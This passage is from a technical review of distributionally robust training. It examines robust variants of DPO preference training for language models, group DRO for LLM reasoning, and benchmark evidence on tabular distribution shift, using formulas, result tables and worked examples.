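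Wen and colleagues chose each method's budget based on its average performance over several validation data sets. If those data sets included the shifted conditions, the results are better than an operator could expect from tuning only on data from before the shift.

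## Evidence from trained models, including language models

The loss of a large neural network is non-convex, so every practical method only approximates the exact solution. With a reweighting set, the user can still compute the trained network's robust risk on the training data, but not how much lower another network's risk could have been. With a transport set, the user usually can't compute even the trained network's robust risk.

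Most of the evidence comes from training networks in different ways and testing them on shifted data. A poor result may come from the approximation, the ambiguity set or the network.

### Preference training in brief

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) makes DPO robust because a model's users may not share the preferences of the people who labelled the data.

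DPO assumes that each answer a has a hidden reward r(a), and that labellers prefer a⁺ to a⁻ with probability σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The aim is a model with a high expected reward, minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. (This β is unrelated to the failure probability β used earlier.) The best such model gives each answer a probability πₓ(a) proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

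r(a) = β log( πₓ(a)/π_ref(a) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore skip the rewards and minimise the average of

ℓ(x, z) = −log σ(βh), where h = log( πₓ(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺) ) − log( πₓ(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻) )

Here z is a prompt with its two answers and label, and x is the model's parameters. At the start of training, h = 0, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, h becomes log 4, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

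Xu and colleagues make this loss robust over either a Wasserstein ball or a KL ball.

### From a Wasserstein ball to a gradient penalty

An exact adversary would have to search over all possible prompts and answers. Xu and colleagues replace it with the gradient penalty described earlier:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + ρ₀ √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the data and ρ₀ plays the role of the radius. The theorem they cite makes this accurate when the radius shrinks like 1/√N. Such a radius suits sampling error, but a difference between labellers and users doesn't shrink as the data set grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the shifts that the method is meant for.

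Their code departs further from the original problem. Text tokens are discrete, so the penalty can't use a gradient with respect to them and instead uses the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent them inside the network. The adversary can move these vectors to values that correspond to no text, but it can't change which answer the labeller preferred.

The code also drops the square root, because each processor handles only a few pairs at a time and the root of such a small average is noisy. Each pair then has the loss ℓᵢ + ρ₀‖∇ℓᵢ‖². Xu and colleagues justify this as an upper bound, but that holds only if the average squared gradient is at least 1. If it is 0.01, the new penalty is a tenth of the old one. The squared penalty is better justified as the earlier penalty for a fixed multiplier λ, ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²/(2λ). Choosing ρ₀ then sets λ instead of the radius, and ρ₀ = 0.005 corresponds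 to λ = 100.

### From a KL ball to a reweighting

As before, the KL adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). This follows from setting the derivative of Σᵢ qᵢ( ℓᵢ − λ log(N qᵢ) − μ ) with respect to each weight to zero, where μ keeps the sum of the weights at 1. An exact method would find the λ that matches the radius and update it whenever the losses changed. Xu and colleagues instead fix λ at a constant τ and compute the weights within each batch. The radius is then zero at the start of training, when all the losses are equal, and grows as they spread out. Computing the weights within batches of 128 pairs also introduces the bias of any small-batch method.

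The method's behavior depends heavily on τ. At β = 0.01, the value in the larger experiments, a pair with h = 0 has a loss of 0.693 and one with h = 10 has a loss of 0.644. The first pair gets 1.6 times the weight of the second at τ = 0.1, but about 17,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005, where training comes close to using only the highest-loss pair in each batch.

### Where the guarantee stops

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for log-linear models, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. If every distribution in the ambiguity set covers the features well, the robust loss has a single minimum. The error in the trained parameters then shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of training data, compared with N^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as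 much.

The theorem concerns exact minimisers of the robust loss, so its guarantee doesn't cover training that replaces that loss with a gradient penalty or fixed-τ weights, even for a log-linear model. It also doesn't cover neural networks, even with the original robust loss, because the proof needs strong convexity. Xu and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to smooth networks, but smoothness doesn't provide strong convexity.

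The proof also has a gap. It bounds the sampling error for one fixed set of parameters, then applies this bound to the trained parameters, which depend on the same data. Closing the gap would normally add to the bound a term that grows with model size. Even a complete proof would show only that training approaches the best robust parameters, not that the ball contains the preferences of future users.

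### What the preference experiments found

In the smallest experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the shift grew, while both robust versions remained stable. They also trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test scores, including three not used in training. In both experiments a reward model supplied the preferences, so changes in its scores simulated changes in people's preferences.

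A third experiment tested general skills on a public leaderboard. The table gives selected scores and the average of all six benchmarks.

| Model size and method | Instruction following | Maths | Multistep reasoning | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1B, KL, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1B, Wasserstein, ρ₀ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
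| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3B, KL, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3B, Wasserstein, ρ₀ = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KL, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The KL version made large gains on instruction following and, in the bigger models, on maths, but at 8B parameters it lost 8 points on multistep reasoning. Xu and colleagues didn't run the Wasserstein version at that size because it needs a second gradient computation in every update.

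Oddly, the 8B model scored lower on maths after DPO than the 1B model did. DPO may have damaged the larger model, and the KL version may have damaged it less. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before training, which would show whether this happened. All these runs also used β = 0.01, so the ordinary baseline had a well-chosen stopping time but not a tuned β. A larger β keeps a model closer to its reference and might have prevented the same damage.

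### The same objective with the opposite weights

A year earlier, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also combined DPO with a KL ball, to protect training from wrong labels. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

−τ log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ/τ) )

The minus sign inside Dr. DPO's exponential reverses the weighting. Weights are now proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/τ), so pairs with lower loss get more weight. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the average loss is 0.55. With τ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives nearly all the weight to the first pair, and its objective is 0.17. The KL version of Xu and colleagues gives nearly all the weight to the second pair, and the corresponding value, τ log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ), is 0.93.

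The reweighting that Wu and colleagues call a worst case is the one most favourable to the model, so their objective doesn't bound the loss under other distributions. Giving more weight to pairs with low loss makes sense if the labels are unreliable, because mislabelled pairs tend to have high loss.

Wu and colleagues compared DPO with Dr. DPO on about 170,000 dialogues, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and swapping the labels of up to 40% of the training pairs. With no swaps, DPO predicted 63.6% of held-out preferences correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% swapped, the figures were 55.2% and 58.8%. Most of Dr. DPO's advantage was therefore present without added noise, which they attribute to wrong labels in the original data. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the data set. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no swaps to 61.7% with 40% swapped.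 Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model's answers, so the win rate is a less reliable measure than accuracy on held-out preferences.

The two methods treat a pair with a high loss in opposite ways. The pair may be a labelling mistake, which training should ignore, or the sincere preference of a minority, which training should protect. The loss alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so someone choosing between the methods could ask several people to relabel a sample of the pairs with the highest losses.

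### When the groups are known

Group-based robust training, or group DRO, avoids judging single examples. The user divides the data into B groups, such as hospitals or languages, and the adversary chooses only the weight of each group:

minimise over x: max over q of Σ_b q_b L_b(x)

where L_b is the average loss in group b. The adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the inner problem is a comparison of B numbers. The resulting robust risk bounds the expected loss for every mixture of the groups, including one in which a group with 1% of the data becomes the whole population. It doesn't cover a new group, or a change within an existing one.

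Moving all the weight from one group to another at once can make training unstable, so most methods shift it gradually. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, show that the usual exponential weights correspond to the surrogate τ log Σ_b exp(L_b/τ), where L_b is the loss on group b and τ is a temperature. With B groups, the surrogate is never below the worst group's loss and exceeds it by at most τ log B, or about 0.23 for ten groups and τ = 0.1.

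Panaganti and colleagues credit the method to a 2020 paper by Sagawa and co-authors. They trace the older idea of emphasising difficult examples to boosting, a 1990s technique that gives more weight to examples a classifier gets wrong. By 2024, Ramesh and co-authors had applied the method to preference training, with a separate DPO loss for each group.

A network can still overfit when the inner problem takes little compute to solve. Suppose it memorises its training data and reaches zero loss in both of two groups, but on new data it gets 95% right in the large group and 60% in the small one. Every mixture of the training losses is zero, so the adversary's choice of weights has no effect. The same is true of CVaR, chi-square and KL sets. Early stopping, or a strong penalty on the size of the parameters, keeps the training loss from reaching zero, so the adversary can still respond to the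 small group's loss. Setting the group weights from held-out losses is another option.

Early stopping alone can also provide some of the benefit of robust training. In Xu and colleagues' 1B experiments, ordinary DPO's average score was 0.283 after two epochs (passes over the data) and 0.272 after six. The weaker of their two Wasserstein penalties only matched the two-epoch score.

Language data rarely come with useful groups, so Panaganti and colleagues create them during training. They train models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, usually allowing four attempts per problem. One method sorts the problems into ten bins by the model's recent success rate and gives more weight to bins with high losses. A second method gives harder bins more attempts instead of reweighting the bins, keeping the average at four per problem. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems that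 each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Uniform training | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are good results, but they measure overall performance. In a smaller study that measured the worst group, first-attempt accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, while group DRO on fixed problem classes reached 37.7%.

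Some of the gain may have other causes. The reweighting code doesn't normalise the weights, so it can also change the effective step size. The main results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate every method's results. The method also gives no lasting guarantee, because problems change bins as the model improves. A strict worst-group objective might train badly here. The learning signal comes from comparing each attempt with the average for the same problem, so a problem the model always fails provides none.

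### The case against robust training

Most of these studies compare robust training with only a few baselines, on distribution shifts that the researchers constructed. The advantage of robust training often disappears on real shifts when researchers tune the ordinary methods carefully.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from areas such as medicine, finance and education. Each has a natural shift, for example to new schools or another region. They compared 19 methods, including robust training with CVaR, chi-square and group-based uncertainty sets, and none consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Models that were more accurate before the shift also tended to be more accurate after it (correlation 0.81).

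Robust methods sometimes narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but in those cases they also lowered accuracy before the shift. The gap alone can be misleading, because a model that falls from 82% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80% but is less accurate in both conditions.

A more recent paper, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), measures performance on the worst group directly. The next table gives its averages over five data sets for methods that are not given the groups.

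| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-square | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Only chi-square training beat the boosted trees on the worst group. Its lead was less than two points, and its mean score was nearly three points lower. These figures are averages, and results varied widely across data sets. Compared with the ordinary network, KL training raised the worst-group score from 50.1 to 59.7 on one data set and lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on another.

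### When the ambiguity set is wrong

Defenders of robust training can reply that these methods do optimize their stated objective, but that the objective was the wrong one. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2018 paper on divergence sets, already warned that training on the worst-case objective does not necessarily outperform ordinary training on a shift that isn't the worst case.

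*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss after deployment for ordinary training and for robust training over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. Let W be the distance between the training and deployment distributions, and G the steepest slope of the loss. The bound for ordinary training contains the term GW. The bound for robust training replaces W with the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, max(W − ρ, 0), and adds a penalty that grows with ρ. A larger radius therefore lowers the bound only while it reduces the first term faster than it raises the penalty. Because these are upper bounds, they show how robust training could do worse than ordinary training, but don't prove that it does in a given case.

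Many real shifts also don't match the standard sets. For example, a hospital may change its rules on who gets a blood test, which alters both the mix of recorded data and what a missing result implies. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) proposes describing such a change explicitly instead of including every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This requires knowing what might change. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) still calls the design of practically meaningful sets an open problem.

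*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 pairs of training and deployment populations where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in deployment. In 87% of the pairs, over half the loss came from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, and the rest from a change in the mix of inputs. For instance, an income classifier trained in California was 81.7% accurate there but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Ordinary training had done badly because the data lacked relevant information, and adding one variable, labelled ENG, raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%.

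Robust training can't supply missing information, even when its uncertainty set contains the new distribution. Suppose 80% of applicants with the same recorded details repay a loan in the training data, but only 30% do so after deployment. To reproduce this shift, the adversary must raise the share of defaulters from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. CVaR at α = 2/7 allows that, but it also allows every repayment rate from 30% to 100%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the exact robust solution for these applicants is to predict 50%, which gives the same loss whatever the repayment rate. After deployment, that loss is 0.69, compared with 1.19 for the ordinary prediction of 80% and 0.61 for the correct prediction of 30%. The robust model has a lower loss than the ordinary one, but it predicts which of these applicants will repay no better than chance.

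### Telling a bad approximation from a bad set

Accuracy after a distribution shift doesn't show whether the approximation or the uncertainty set caused a poor result. The robust risk can help distinguish them. For a reweighting or group-based set, the user computes it on the training data for both the robust and the ordinary model. If it isn't clearly lower for the robust model, the optimisation failed. If it is lower on the training data but not on held-out data from the same source, the model overfitted. If it is lower on both and the model still does no better after the shift, the uncertainty set is the likely cause. Xu and colleagues report only test scores, so their results don't separate these explanations.

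Another approach keeps the uncertainty set fixed and improves the optimisation. Levy and colleagues could do this in their ImageNet experiment because the problem was convex and they knew a near-optimal value. In the study of demand for a language model service, a more thorough adversarial search led to better decisions, which suggests that the approximation was part of the problem.

Researchers can also construct a shift that they know lies inside the uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they drew 80% of their training data from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions for testing. The older group's share quadrupled, so the set for CVaR at α = 25% contains the test distribution. They report that existing robust methods still performed badly under shifts of this kind. If a method used CVaR at that α or a smaller one, it can't have failed because its set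 excluded the test distribution, but it could have failed because the set was too broad.

TableShift evaluates group-based methods on groups that were absent from training, such as new schools, so no mixture of the training groups had to resemble the test groups. The results may look like a clean test of the uncertainty set because the adversary's problem is trivial to solve, but the set was wrong from the start, and the failure is weak evidence of how well the method optimised.

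With a small labelled sample from the new conditions, the user can also train at several radii and compare the models on that sample. If one radius works well, the uncertainty set had a suitable shape and only its size was wrong. If none does, and the robust risk shows that the optimisation succeeded, the user needs a different set or better data. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample of this kind helps considerably.
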